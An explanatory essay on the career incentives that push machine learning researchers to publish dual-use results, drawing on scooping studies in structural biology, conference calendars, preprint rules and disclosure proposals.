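# Why machine learning researchers publish rather than withhold: priority races, career credit and recruitment

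## What does it mean to withhold a machine learning result, and why does credit depend on publishing?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its researchers usually publish their findings in papers that anyone can read for free, and they often release the code too. Some of these results are dual-use, meaning they can serve harmful as well as beneficial purposes. A researcher withholds a result by not publishing it, by delaying publication, or by publishing it without the details, code or model that others would need to reproduce it.

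Suppose a researcher has found a way to copy a person's voice from a short recording and must decide whether to publish it. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) uses voice cloning as its running example. The technique helps with translation and audio editing, but also with scams, political propaganda and market manipulation. How much harm she risks depends partly on what she releases. Ready-made software would help people with hardly any technical skill, and code or a trained model would help those with some. Even the idea alone might alert a fraudster who had never thought of phoning a victim in a relative's voice.

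Her colleagues would disagree about what she should do. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes a dispute between researchers who want more restraint wherever open publication would empower bad actors and others who want such work published so that people building defences know what is coming. A recent example is *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), which studies how public posts become the sources that AI search tools cite and how easily someone could exploit this. It gives three reasons for publishing: manipulators already sell the service, the measurements help defenders more than attackers who can buy the know-how, and without the measurements nobody could judge how serious the problem is. It withholds the templates for generating the content.

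None of those reasons concerns the researchers' own careers, but researchers also get credit by publishing papers. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) openly asks whether the reputation a researcher gains from an intriguing result is worth the risk that others will turn the result into a weapon.

### Forms of withholding, and which of them earn credit

Publication is a matter of degree. Hagendorff ranks what a researcher can release, from a mere idea through a concept paper, pseudocode (an outline of a program's steps that a computer can't run), a detailed paper, training data, a trained model and source code, up to a finished product. Ovadya and Whittlestone add timing, since a release can come at once, on a set date, after some event, or in stages. An ordinary paper falls somewhere in the middle of this range. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI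 research* (2019) points out that the default is often not the most open option.

Researchers get no credit for results that are kept entirely secret, and the secrecy is not always their choice. In a programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. They found 139 new ways past the systems' safeguards, but the results were never published, reportedly for political reasons, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

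In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic partly withheld their research results. They announced that each had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet and that they had told the US government, but said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, relays this account from the Wall Street Journal. The announcement brings the companies some recognition, but without the dates it cannot settle which of them was first, and independent experts have no method to examine.

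A delayed paper can still earn full credit if nobody else publishes the result first. If a rival does, the researcher has been scooped, a loss that economists have measured. She could at least put the existence of the work on record. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes four levels of disclosure for safety research: full public release, public release with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release, in which the researcher announces the work and the reason for the restriction now and releases the material once the risk has fallen. It is unclear whether a hiring committee would give credit for such an announcement. Navaie designed the scheme to let outsiders audit safety claims, and it hardly addresses priority.

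Researchers who publish a result but leave out some details lose much less credit than those who withhold it entirely. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), on a form of self-spreading malware, omits or blurs some operational details, and the university behind it is setting up a process for vetted researchers to request access. The paper can still be cited like any other. Hagendorff recounts that the makers of Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker, released only pseudocode because they judged that the risk of releasing the code outweighed the benefits, and *Science* still published their paper. He also cites Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in live video, whose inventors published several papers but kept the code. Ovadya and Whittlestone observed that three years later nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product.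 The missing code may be part of the reason, though they also mention how hard it was at the time to hire the necessary engineers.

Researchers often withhold code in the most sensitive work. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks and found that 27 had released source code or prompts. The review found no other concrete safeguard in the papers that withheld them.

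A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with a weaker version and watching for misuse before releasing the next, as OpenAI did with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. The paper can appear with the first version, so the researchers can get credit before the full model is out. Other models may never leave the company. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that employees of the two companies fear some unreleased models are too unsafe to release at all. If no paper describes such a model either, the people who built it look to outsiders like researchers who never published their result.

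A researcher can withhold nearly everything a lazy attacker would want and still have a publication, but she must publish the claim itself, with enough evidence for reviewers to believe it. For many results this is a tolerable compromise. It fails when the claim itself is dangerous, because a competent reader who knows that a method works can rebuild it. In that case she has to choose between credit and caution.

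### Merton's account of priority

Patents aside, a scientist who finds a law of nature or a better way to train a program can't own it as a carpenter owns a table, because anyone who learns of it can use it. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton concluded in 1957 that what remains of a scientist's property in a discovery is "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in it. Stein quotes this passage in her lecture slides, *The Economics of Science*.

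Peers can recognise a contribution only if they know whose it is and the scientist has made it generally accessible. A scientist therefore comes to own a discovery by giving it away. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, a lecture published in 1988, Merton argues that this only seems paradoxical. Those who use the discovery acknowledge it with a citation, and the scientific community treats a failure to cite as theft. Other outward rewards, including income from scientific work, promotion, and access to equipment and colleagues, come from recognition.

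Into the seventeenth century many investigators kept their findings secret. Henry Oldenburg, who edited the new *Transactions* of the Royal Society in London, persuaded them to disclose their findings openly in exchange for an honorific right to the knowledge they gave away. He was dealing with people who hoarded knowledge for themselves, and his trade made no provision for someone who stays silent for other people's sake. Neither does the system that grew out of it, which if anything counts against such a person. *The reward system of science* explains that Merton thought science rewards those who live up to its norms, one of which is the free sharing of findings, which he called communism.

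Being first matters because recognition goes to originality. Priority, the credit for making a discovery before anyone else, is easily lost because people so often make the same discovery independently. Merton assembled 264 such cases in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his broader hypothesis that all discoveries are in principle multiple, and that it is the ones made only once that need explaining. If that is right, a researcher who withholds a result should expect someone else to publish it and take the credit.

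The 264 cases do not prove the hypothesis, because they are a collection of known multiples, with no count of the discoveries that only one person made. The hypothesis also includes the words "in principle", so any counterexample can be explained away by supposing that the rivals gave up when the first paper appeared. Still, the cryptographic findings of 2026 fit Merton's picture fairly well. Two companies made them separately, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier expects other researchers to reproduce them soon with unrestricted AI, if nobody has already. Another cryptographer, Nick Sullivan, also sees signs of this but supports temporary secrecy because it gives defenders time, 凤凰网 reports. Both may be right. A few months of silence can greatly help the people who have to replace the broken cryptography, though it does nothing for the finder's claim to priority.

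### Papers, citations and authorship

Machine learning researchers earn recognition mainly through papers at peer-reviewed conferences, where other researchers judge each submission. The best known are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. These papers earn the kind of credit that researchers in many other sciences get from the journal article they publish after a conference talk. Machine learning researchers usually also post a preprint, a public copy that has not yet been reviewed, on the server arXiv.

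Some AI research skips peer review and appears as preprints, blog posts or code, according to *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) by Partnership on AI, which brings together AI companies, academics and civil society groups. This leaves few points at which anyone could stop a risky paper. Hagendorff reports that mathematicians asked whether they would publish an algorithm that breaks encryption typically answer, "I would publish it on arXiv immediately."

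Employers and universities often summarize the citations to a researcher's published papers with a single number, the h-index. It is the largest number *h* such that *h* of her papers have at least *h* citations each. A researcher whose five papers have 40, 12, 6, 5 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4. If she publishes a sixth paper and it receives 30 citations, her h-index rises to 5. If she withholds that result, her h-index stays at 4, just as it would if she had found nothing.

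Credit also depends on the order of names. On most machine learning papers the first author did the largest share of the work, and is often a doctoral student, while the last is the senior researcher who supervised it. Readers do not always follow this order when they assign credit. Merton describes two joint papers that the geneticist R. C. Lewontin and the biochemist J. L. Hubby published back to back in one journal issue, with the order of their names reversed. The paper with Lewontin in the senior position drew about 525 citations, and the other about 310. The two men attributed the difference to Lewontin's greater fame among population geneticists. Merton called this the Matthew effect, in which the already famous get more than their share of credit. Lewontin's paper also contained the results and Hubby's only the method, so fame may not explain the whole difference. A newcomer therefore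 probably has more to gain or lose from a single visible paper than an established researcher does.

This record matters most directly to researchers at universities. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. They pay their researchers a salary and can decide what those researchers publish. But the two groups overlap. Many academics hold posts at a university and a company at once, and people from corporate labs write and review many of the papers, so one piece of work can fall under two sets of expectations.

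### Safety, commercial advantage and reputation

People withhold results to prevent misuse, to keep them from competitors, or to protect or improve their own standing. The motive matters because evidence about one is easily cited for another. If companies delay papers to guard trade secrets, that shows what happens when secrecy benefits the people keeping it, but it is poor evidence about the researcher with the voice-cloning method, who gains nothing by her silence. She loses the same credit whatever her reason, however, so measurements of what scientists lose to a faster rival do apply to her.

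It is hard for outsiders to tell the motives for withholding apart. Critics have attacked technology companies for publishing papers without data or code, and Partnership on AI concedes that a legitimate worry about consequences is difficult to distinguish from an effort to protect proprietary technology. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) warns that "alternative release strategies" could become a loophole that lets interested parties suppress information without having to answer for censorship. In the review of cyberattack papers, researchers recognised their work as dual-use in 19 of the 27 papers that came with source code or prompts, but in only 12 of the 27 that came without them. With samples this small, the gap could be due to chance. Still, in the remaining 15 papers researchers held material back without showing any such concern, and safety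 is not the obvious explanation for those.

Concern for reputation can encourage secrecy in different ways. Merton observed that the stress on originality leads some scientists to hoard their own data while making free use of other people's, so the wish for credit itself produces secrecy for a time. An institution may also prefer to keep an awkward finding out of sight, as happened with the NIST study if the reports of political pressure are correct. And calling something too dangerous to release attracts attention. Hagendorff warns that withholding can serve as marketing, and The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recalls that part of the research community dismissed OpenAI's caution in 2019 as a publicity stunt. Anthropic had much more evidence of danger when it held back its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, because the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating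 systems and browsers. Such evidence makes a safety motive credible but doesn't exclude the others, since a company can have a sound safety reason for a restriction and also profit from it.

Navaie proposes requiring a committee that includes outsiders to record who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, what could reduce it, how much to release, and when to review the decision. Its members would sign a public log entry, and anyone could challenge the restriction. Without such a process, Navaie argues, an exception for dangerous information may become a cover for "selective opacity". However, the same four levels of disclosure also allow for commercial confidentiality, and the committee's template covers only misuse.

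## How much does a researcher lose by being scooped?

The best measurements of what a scientist loses when a rival publishes first come from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Structural biologists leave a record even when they lose a race, whereas in most fields a scooped team can quietly drop its project and outsiders never learn that there was a race. The economists Hill and Stein (2025) used that record in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* to compare teams that had finished the same work at nearly the same time.

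### How Protein Data Bank records identify a race

The Protein Data Bank is a public archive of molecular structures. Journals require researchers to deposit a structure there before publishing a paper about it, and most researchers do so around the time they submit the manuscript. The archive keeps the structure hidden until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later, or for a year if no paper appears. Every entry therefore has a deposit date and a release date. The archive also groups proteins with similar chemical sequences, so an outsider can tell when two teams have solved the same or nearly the same molecule.

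Hill and Stein counted a race whenever one team's structure became public after a second team had deposited its own version but before that version became public. The second team had therefore finished its work without seeing the winner's, and would probably have been first if the winner had not existed. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 projects, about 5% of all those in the archive for the period. They left out near-ties, in which the two releases came less than two weeks apart.

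In one of these races, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, were working on the same pair of bound proteins. The Leiden team collected its experimental data in February 2012, seven months before the Irvine team, but the Irvine team deposited its structure a week earlier, in March 2013. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's, which was almost identical, in August. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations over five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

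If better teams usually won, the citation gap between winners and losers would partly reflect their ability. Stronger teams did have a slight edge, with 28% of the winning projects coming from a top-50 university, against 22% of the losing ones. But judging by the teams' past records, Hill and Stein would have expected the winners to get only about 6% more citations. When they adjusted for such differences, the estimated citation loss fell from 24.5% to 21%. Luck seems to have decided many of these races, which makes the comparison informative.

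### What the losing teams lost

Most losing teams still published. Winning projects led to a paper 88% of the time, and losing projects were only 2.6 percentage points less likely to do so. Winning projects reached one of the ten leading journals 32% of the time, and losing projects were about 6 points less likely to. Over five years, winning projects averaged 29 citations and losing ones received 21% fewer. A typical pair therefore split its citations about 56 to 44, whereas economists had often modelled such races as winner-take-all.

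Much of the citation loss arose because losing papers appeared in lesser journals. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the citation gap was 16%, and it shrank to 4% once Hill and Stein controlled for the journal. Editors at the top journals seem reluctant to take a paper whose result is already public. Some losing papers appeared in journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, but 90% of those were already under review when the rival's structure came out.

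The loss also grew with the delay. Hill and Stein found no difference in citations when the two releases came within a month of each other, but a gap of about 50% when the loser was eight months behind. They warn that slow teams may differ from fast ones in other ways, so the delay may not explain the whole gap. Still, the 21% average describes teams that had already deposited their work and came out about four months after the winner. A researcher who deliberately holds a result back for longer would probably lose more than that if a rival beat her.

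Hill and Stein also looked at 1,778 projects whose teams had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when the rival's appeared. Those who carried on took 1.4 years longer than teams that had already deposited. They added further structures to their papers, wrote more about what the protein does, and used the winner's structure to help solve their own. They still had a citation gap of 28%. Teams that gave up left no deposit and are not in the estimate, so the true average loss from an early defeat is probably larger.

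In the five years after a race, scientists on losing teams also received 20% fewer citations to their other new work than scientists on winning teams. The loss was 34% for novices, who had been publishing for seven years or less, and 16% for veterans. About 47% of the novices who won published something else in the life and medical sciences within five years, and the share was about 6 percentage points lower among those who lost. Over ten years, the differences were smaller and too imprecise to support firm conclusions. A doctoral student therefore has more reason to fear being scooped than her supervisor does, even when they are working on the same paper.

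Reputation changed how much a team gained from being first. Hill and Stein ranked teams by the citations their earlier records would predict. Between evenly matched teams, the winner got about 55% of the pair's citations. A high-ranked team that beat a low-ranked one got 65%, but a low-ranked team that beat a high-ranked one got only 46%, less than the rival it had beaten. Merton's Matthew effect, in which well-known scientists get more credit than lesser-known ones for similar work, seems to explain this gap, at least in outline. Better work does not seem to explain it, because the protein structures hardly differed in quality.

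These shares also suggest that a famous laboratory gives up less by delaying a paper than an unknown one does. When a low-ranked team races a high-ranked one, the low-ranked team gets 46% of the citations if it wins and 35% if it loses, a drop of about a quarter. The high-ranked team gets 65% if it wins and 54% if it loses, a drop of about a sixth. This arithmetic is rough, since the shares come from different races and the total number of citations varies between them, but the pattern fits the career results.

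### What scientists expect to lose

Scientists expect to lose much more than this from being scooped. Hill and Stein emailed 8,984 structural biologists and received 822 replies. They asked each to imagine having just finished a very promising project, then learning that a competitor had published the result in *Science*. If the competitor's paper received 100 citations, respondents expected their own to receive 41 on average, or 59% fewer.

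| | Scientists' estimate | All races in the archive | Races most like the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Only 9% of the people they contacted replied, and those who worry most about rivals may have been the most likely to answer. Hill and Stein suggest that the 27% figure may be high partly because some respondents had in mind a looser kind of overlap than two teams solving the same protein. Neither explanation easily accounts for an expected citation loss almost three times the measured one. Hill told Kellogg Insight, in *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not".

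The fear of being scooped may affect behaviour more than the loss itself does, because a researcher deciding whether to delay publication can only act on what she expects. As early as 1974, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom published a survey in which nearly two-thirds of scientists said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, and a third were moderately or very concerned that it would happen to their current work.

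### Why the most promising projects are rushed

Economists have long modelled research as a race. In some classic patent-race models from around 1980, each firm's spending raises its chance of a breakthrough at any moment, and past effort makes no difference. In Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti's 2017 model, a researcher who already has an idea can improve it by working longer, but someone else may publish first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) extends this approach by letting scientists choose which projects to pursue and giving the runner-up some credit.

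Their model has two scientists working on the same project, neither of whom can see how far the other has got. Each first decides how much to invest in getting started, for example in preliminary experiments, and a larger investment makes success at this stage more likely. A scientist who succeeds then chooses how many months, *m*, to work before publishing. The quality of the work, *Q*(*m*), rises with time, but each extra month adds less than the one before. The project also has a potential, *P*, which is what it would be worth if done perfectly. The first to publish receives a share *a* of the project's value and the runner-up a smaller share *b*. If *p* is the chance of being first, the scientist chooses *m* to maximise

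exp(−*dm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

where *d* is the rate at which she discounts rewards that come later. Another month of work raises *Q* but lowers *p*. She publishes when the gain in quality no longer makes up for the added risk of coming second and the longer wait. That moment comes sooner if second place pays much less than first, if a rival is likely to be in the race, or if rivals tend to start at about the same time.

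*P* multiplies the whole expression, so a project's importance does not by itself change the best time to publish. It matters because it attracts competitors, and as a result work on the most important questions is the most rushed. Both scientists invest more in starting a promising project. Because each knows that the other has the same reason to do so, each expects a race and hurries.

To test this, Hill and Stein took 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein in the archive. They estimated each project's potential from what scientists could have known beforehand, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers about the protein. These estimates were rough, accounting for only about 18% of the variation in how papers ranked by citations. They measured quality by how detailed the experimental data were and how well the proposed structure fitted them.

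Among ordinary university and company teams, they compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were about 4 percentage points more likely to end in a race, from a base of about 6%. Teams went from data collection to deposit two and a half months faster on these projects, and the projects' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

The quality gap seems to be only partly due to promising proteins being harder to solve. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, which predicts difficulty well, the gap shrank by only about a tenth. They then looked at structural genomics consortia, publicly funded groups whose task was to map as many different proteins as possible. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, against 83% for other teams, so they had much less reason to worry about priority. Their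 work on promising proteins suffered less than other teams' work did, which would not have happened if difficulty were the whole explanation.

The consortia spent slightly longer on promising proteins, while other teams spent less time on them. In both groups, quality fell as a protein's potential rose, but it fell more steeply among the ordinary teams. From these differences, Hill and Stein estimate that competition lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations and shortens projects by more than four months. The consortia also tended to work on smaller and less studied proteins, so competition may not explain the whole difference. But they did publish some papers and may have felt some pressure to be first, in which case the 0.4 estimate is too low.

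In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein also randomly varied what they told 309 structural biologists about an imaginary project. Those told that it would probably reach a top journal put the chance of a competing team at 72%, compared with 57% among those told to expect a middling journal. In a second scenario, respondents who thought a rival was likely planned to spend 11 months finishing the work, compared with 17 months for those who thought a rival was unlikely. Those expecting a rival also planned 3.4% fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, but most of the time saved must have come from elsewhere.

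Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to start again with a new experiment. The first improved version came after 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein put the cost of this repeated work since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The range is wide because it is hard to tell which repeats were meant as improvements and how much each one cost.

### What a delay costs in expected credit

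In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist who takes longer gets a better paper. But if the researcher with the voice-cloning method has already finished her paper and is only waiting for banks to improve their fraud checks, each month lowers her chance of being first without improving the paper. On this reasoning, a delay for safety is the hardest kind to justify on career grounds, and competition would eliminate such delays before it eliminated useful experiments.

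Suppose a researcher delays publishing a result while rivals find and publish the same result at a constant rate *r* per month. The chance that she is still first after *T* months is exp(−*rT*). With *r* = 0.1 and a delay of six months, this is exp(−0.6), or 55%, so there is a 45% chance that someone beats her. If she would lose 21% of the credit by coming second, her average loss from the delay is 0.45 × 21%, or about 9.5%. If she believes she would lose 59%, she expects to lose about 27%.

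The value of *r* is purely illustrative. The result depends heavily on it, as the following figures for a six-month delay show.

| Rate *r* per month | Chance of still being first | Expected loss if second place costs 21% | Expected loss if second place costs 59% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 89% | 2% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 9.5% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 18% | 49% |

The 21% columns probably understate the loss from a deliberate delay, because the penalty grew with the time between the two releases. If the penalty for coming second were 50%, as it was for teams eight months behind, the expected loss at *r* = 0.1 would be about 23%. She would still keep more than three-quarters of the credit, whereas she would lose all of it by never publishing, whatever the value of *r*.

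A researcher who delays publication by a few months loses far less credit than one who never publishes. If she overestimates how much she would lose by coming second, she may reject even a short delay that would do her career little harm. A delay puts the most credit at risk when rivals are close behind, which is also when it does the least to keep the result from the public.

### What carries over to machine learning

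No one seems to have made a comparable measurement for machine learning. Hill and Stein knew of no other field in which they could have estimated the effect of priority as reliably, and machine learning has no archive where teams must confidentially deposit finished work. A search for pairs of similar papers that appeared close together would miss every team that abandoned its project after seeing the other's paper. Those teams lost the most, so the estimate would be too low.

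The lack of an archive in machine learning also hurts the researcher who is scooped. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David argued in 1994 that a team publishing second cannot prove it would have succeeded without the first team's paper. In structural biology, an archive deposit made before the rival's release is good evidence that the second team succeeded independently. A machine learning researcher who has kept her method on her own computer for six months usually has no evidence that would convince a stranger, so her paper may look like an imitation.

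Some differences between the fields suggest that machine learning researchers lose less. A protein has one correct structure, so the second paper about it adds little except confirmation. Two machine learning teams with the same idea have often tested it on different data or explained it differently, and the later team can rewrite its paper around what is still new. Many conferences also tell reviewers not to count very recent similar papers against a submission. If most of the penalty comes from editors and reviewers, as it did in structural biology, such rules could remove much of it for a researcher who is only slightly late.

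The faster pace of machine learning, however, suggests a larger loss. Structural biologists typically spent more than a year between collecting their data and depositing a structure. Machine learning projects can take a few months, and researchers usually post a preprint without waiting for a journal, so a six-month delay may cover a whole round of competing work. During that delay, a better method can also make a result out of date, even if nobody has copied it. The constant rate *r* does not capture this loss, which a researcher can suffer even if she is still first.

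The number of possible rivals has grown quickly too. Researchers submitted 3,240 papers to NeurIPS in 2017 and 21,575 in 2025, and submissions to ICML rose from 1,676 to 12,107 over the same period. This growth makes it harder for a researcher to be confident that nobody else is working on her idea, though her chance of being scooped need not have risen as much, since many of the newcomers work on different problems.

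The evidence that competition makes researchers hurry is somewhat better in other fields. Hill and Stein put their survey scenarios to scientists in fields ranging from cell biology and ecology to optics and social psychology, and received 8,237 complete replies. In every field, those who expected a rival planned to finish sooner, and in almost every field they also planned fewer checks. The survey did not cover computer science, and fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted replied.

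Hill and Stein write that their argument holds in a new field only if researchers broadly agree on which problems are promising, lose something significant by coming second, and do better work when they have more time. Machine learning probably meets these conditions where many teams are trying to improve the same kind of model on the same tests. It meets them less well where someone starts a line of work that others had not thought worth pursuing. A researcher who finds an unexpected kind of misuse may therefore have more time than she fears before someone scoops her.

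The evidence from machine learning itself is mostly complaints. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a one-year moratorium on papers for the whole community, as VentureBeat reported in *Why a slow movement for machine learning could be a good thing* (2020). He thought it might let people think without "sprinting/hustling/spamming" toward deadlines. His proposal shows that at least one prominent researcher felt the pressure, but it doesn't measure how much a late paper loses. A collective pause makes sense because nobody would lose priority if everyone stopped at once, whereas a researcher who pauses alone risks being scooped.

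Structural biologists once had an informal custom that protected people who took their time. When a scientist announced that she had grown crystals of a protein, often the most uncertain step in determining its structure, others usually left the rest of the problem to her. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, and structural biologists now keep their current work quiet. A similar courtesy toward machine learning researchers who delay a result for safety would face the same difficulty in a much larger and faster field.

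## How do preprints and conference deadlines decide who was first?

Machine learning researchers mostly credit whoever posted a paper first, usually on arXiv. Conference reviewers follow separate rules and don't penalize a paper for appearing shortly after a rival's. A researcher can therefore post first and still be rejected by the conference.

### One paper from result to print

Suppose the researcher with the voice-cloning method finishes it on 1 May 2026 and posts a preprint the same day. arXiv records the submission date of the preprint and of each later version. Moderators check that the paper belongs on the server, but nobody reviews it for correctness, so the date proves only that she had written this text by then. If she adds the decisive experiment in August, she can claim only an August date for it. She also can't remove the paper completely, because arXiv keeps the earlier versions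 of withdrawn papers online.

Five days later she submits the paper to NeurIPS. The *Call For Papers 2026* lists a 6 May deadline, with decisions on 24 September and the conference in December. She may not send the paper to another conference before the decision, because NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all forbid parallel submission.

NeurIPS accepted about one in four submissions in 2025. If it rejects hers, the next of the three conferences is ICLR. Papers for ICLR were due by 25 September, one day after the NeurIPS decisions, but abstracts were due by 18 September, while NeurIPS was still considering her paper. Registering an abstract by then would arguably have broken the ban on parallel submission. If she didn't register one, she must wait for ICML. Huang, Mairal and colleagues, in *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, give its deadline as 22 January 2027 and its opening day as 31 July, fifteen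 months after she finished her paper.

Suppose a researcher posts a preprint on 1 May. A rival has the earlier date only by posting before then. But a rival who posts in June may still get into a conference at the first attempt and have a peer-reviewed paper while hers is still a preprint. Readers who want a reviewed source may then cite the rival.

Her preprint's date is also hard to use in review. All three conferences are double-blind, so authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. ICML lets authors post preprints but forbids the submitted version to refer to one that carries their names, and NeurIPS tells reviewers not to search for it. A reviewer who comes across the rival's June paper may conclude that she was the follower. At NeurIPS, the area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews, decides how to date other work, so she could probably explain the order of events to the chair.

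### Thousands of decisions on one day

Each conference now receives far more papers than its reviewers can comfortably handle. The NeurIPS figures come from *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025), and those for ICLR's latest round come from ICLR (2026). The other acceptance counts come from abinzzz (2026), a personal site that compiles official paper lists. Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary*, an unofficial tracker, lists 2,993 withdrawals from ICLR 2025 as 25.64% of submissions, which implies about 11,670 submissions in total.

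| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | about 11,670 | 3,703 | about 32% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,257 | about 27% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |

Submissions to ICML seem to have doubled in a year. Library Learning Space (2026) reported that the conference rejected 497 papers, roughly 2% of its 2026 submissions, because their authors had broken its rules on using AI to review other papers. That implies about 25,000 submissions.

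Thousands of research groups finish their work at different times, but a conference deadline makes them all decide by the same day whether to submit. ICML grants no extensions. In the 2026–27 round, there were 98 days between the ICML and NeurIPS deadlines, 142 between NeurIPS and ICLR, and 119 between ICLR and ICML. A researcher who wants one more day to think about misuse may therefore have to wait three to five months for the next deadline.

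Under the same calendar, delaying a paper sometimes doesn't delay its review. If she finishes on 10 May, just after the NeurIPS deadline, she can spend four months warning banks about voice cloning and still submit to ICLR, her next option anyway, though a rival might post first. If she finishes on 5 May, waiting four months means missing the NeurIPS round.

Rejected authors face a similar rush. ICML announced its 2026 decisions on 30 April, which left them four days to register an abstract with NeurIPS and six to submit the paper. This is hardly enough time to reconsider whether to publish a result at all, especially if several co-authors have already waited three months.

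Submission limits add to the pressure on newcomers. For its 2027 conference, ICLR allows each author at most 20 papers, and only one paper on which no author has published at a major venue. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the first limit the year before. The second matters more, because about a fifth of ICLR 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, and about 40% of those came from people who had submitted several such papers. A newcomer with two results now has to pick one for review and leave the other for a later conference, though she can post both on arXiv. ICLR's organisers write that much of the growth in machine learning research came before AI tools could contribute seriously to it, but that these tools now make paper-like documents easy to produce. They ask experienced authors for "your slow science", but don't offer to disregard rival papers published in the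 meantime.

Researchers can avoid conference deadlines by submitting to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) or the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which both take papers all year. TMLR's reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested. They don't require the result to be new, so coming second is less of an obstacle there. NeurIPS (2026) invited 88 journal papers to its December conference, including 64 from TMLR and 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, far fewer than the more than 5,000 papers it accepted through its main track the year before.

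### Posting early to stake a claim

Peer review takes months and posting to arXiv takes days, so a researcher who fears a rival has good reason to post a paper as soon as it is presentable, and sometimes even before then. NeurIPS says its preprint rules exist partly to let authors have "the date-stamp of a public preprint". By late 2024, arXiv was receiving about 24,000 papers a month, with more in computer science than in any other field.

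Language researchers had less freedom to post preprints until early 2024, when the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, abolished its anonymity period. The rule barred authors from posting preprints under their own names from one month before a submission deadline until the decision. Someone who finished a paper two weeks before the deadline had to choose between posting it immediately to get an early public date and submitting it to that round of the conference. The rule was meant to keep reviewing fair, not to prevent misuse, but it gave some authors a reason to withhold their work for a few months.

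In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section announced that it would accept survey articles and position papers only after peer review, because it was receiving hundreds of surveys a month. Ordinary research papers are exempt, so a researcher can still post a new voice-cloning method within days, while a position paper arguing that such methods should stay private must first pass peer review.

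*Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (Feldman, Lo and Ammar, 2018) found that, among papers accepted by leading computer science conferences, those posted on arXiv before the acceptance decision received 65% more citations in the following year than those posted after it. The comparison adjusted for the authors' earlier citation records, the conference and time on arXiv. It could not fully adjust for quality, and researchers may hurry to post the papers they think are best. The gap therefore probably overestimates the effect of posting early, and it doesn't separate the benefit of being first from the benefit of being seen.

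Posting early seems to matter less for acceptance. In *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022 and found at most a small effect, with no clear advantage for well-known authors or institutions. A researcher who waits for the decision before posting to arXiv therefore loses little with reviewers, and her main risk is that a rival posts first.

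### Which rival papers count as concurrent

A conference treats a rival's paper as concurrent work if it appeared too recently for the author to have reasonably taken it into account. The three conferences define concurrent work differently in their 2026 rules.

| Conference | Rival papers treated as concurrent | Does an older arXiv-only paper count as prior work? |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Online after 1 March, for a 6 May deadline | Yes |
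| ICML | Made public less than two months before the deadline | Yes |
| ICLR | Published at a peer-reviewed venue in the last two months | No |

NeurIPS says it applies its rule on concurrent work to arXiv papers and published papers alike. It won't reject a submission because of a concurrent paper, but it gives very similar papers extra scrutiny for plagiarism. Any paper that influenced the submission counts as prior work, regardless of its date. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* describes work inside its two-month window as independent research that authors don't have to discuss.

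ICLR is more lenient towards a researcher whose work appears after a rival's preprint. It says authors "may be excused for not knowing about" papers that no peer-reviewed venue has published, and it forbids reviewers to reject a submission for lacking a comparison with one. This protects a researcher who has withheld her results for a long time, if her rival has only posted on arXiv.

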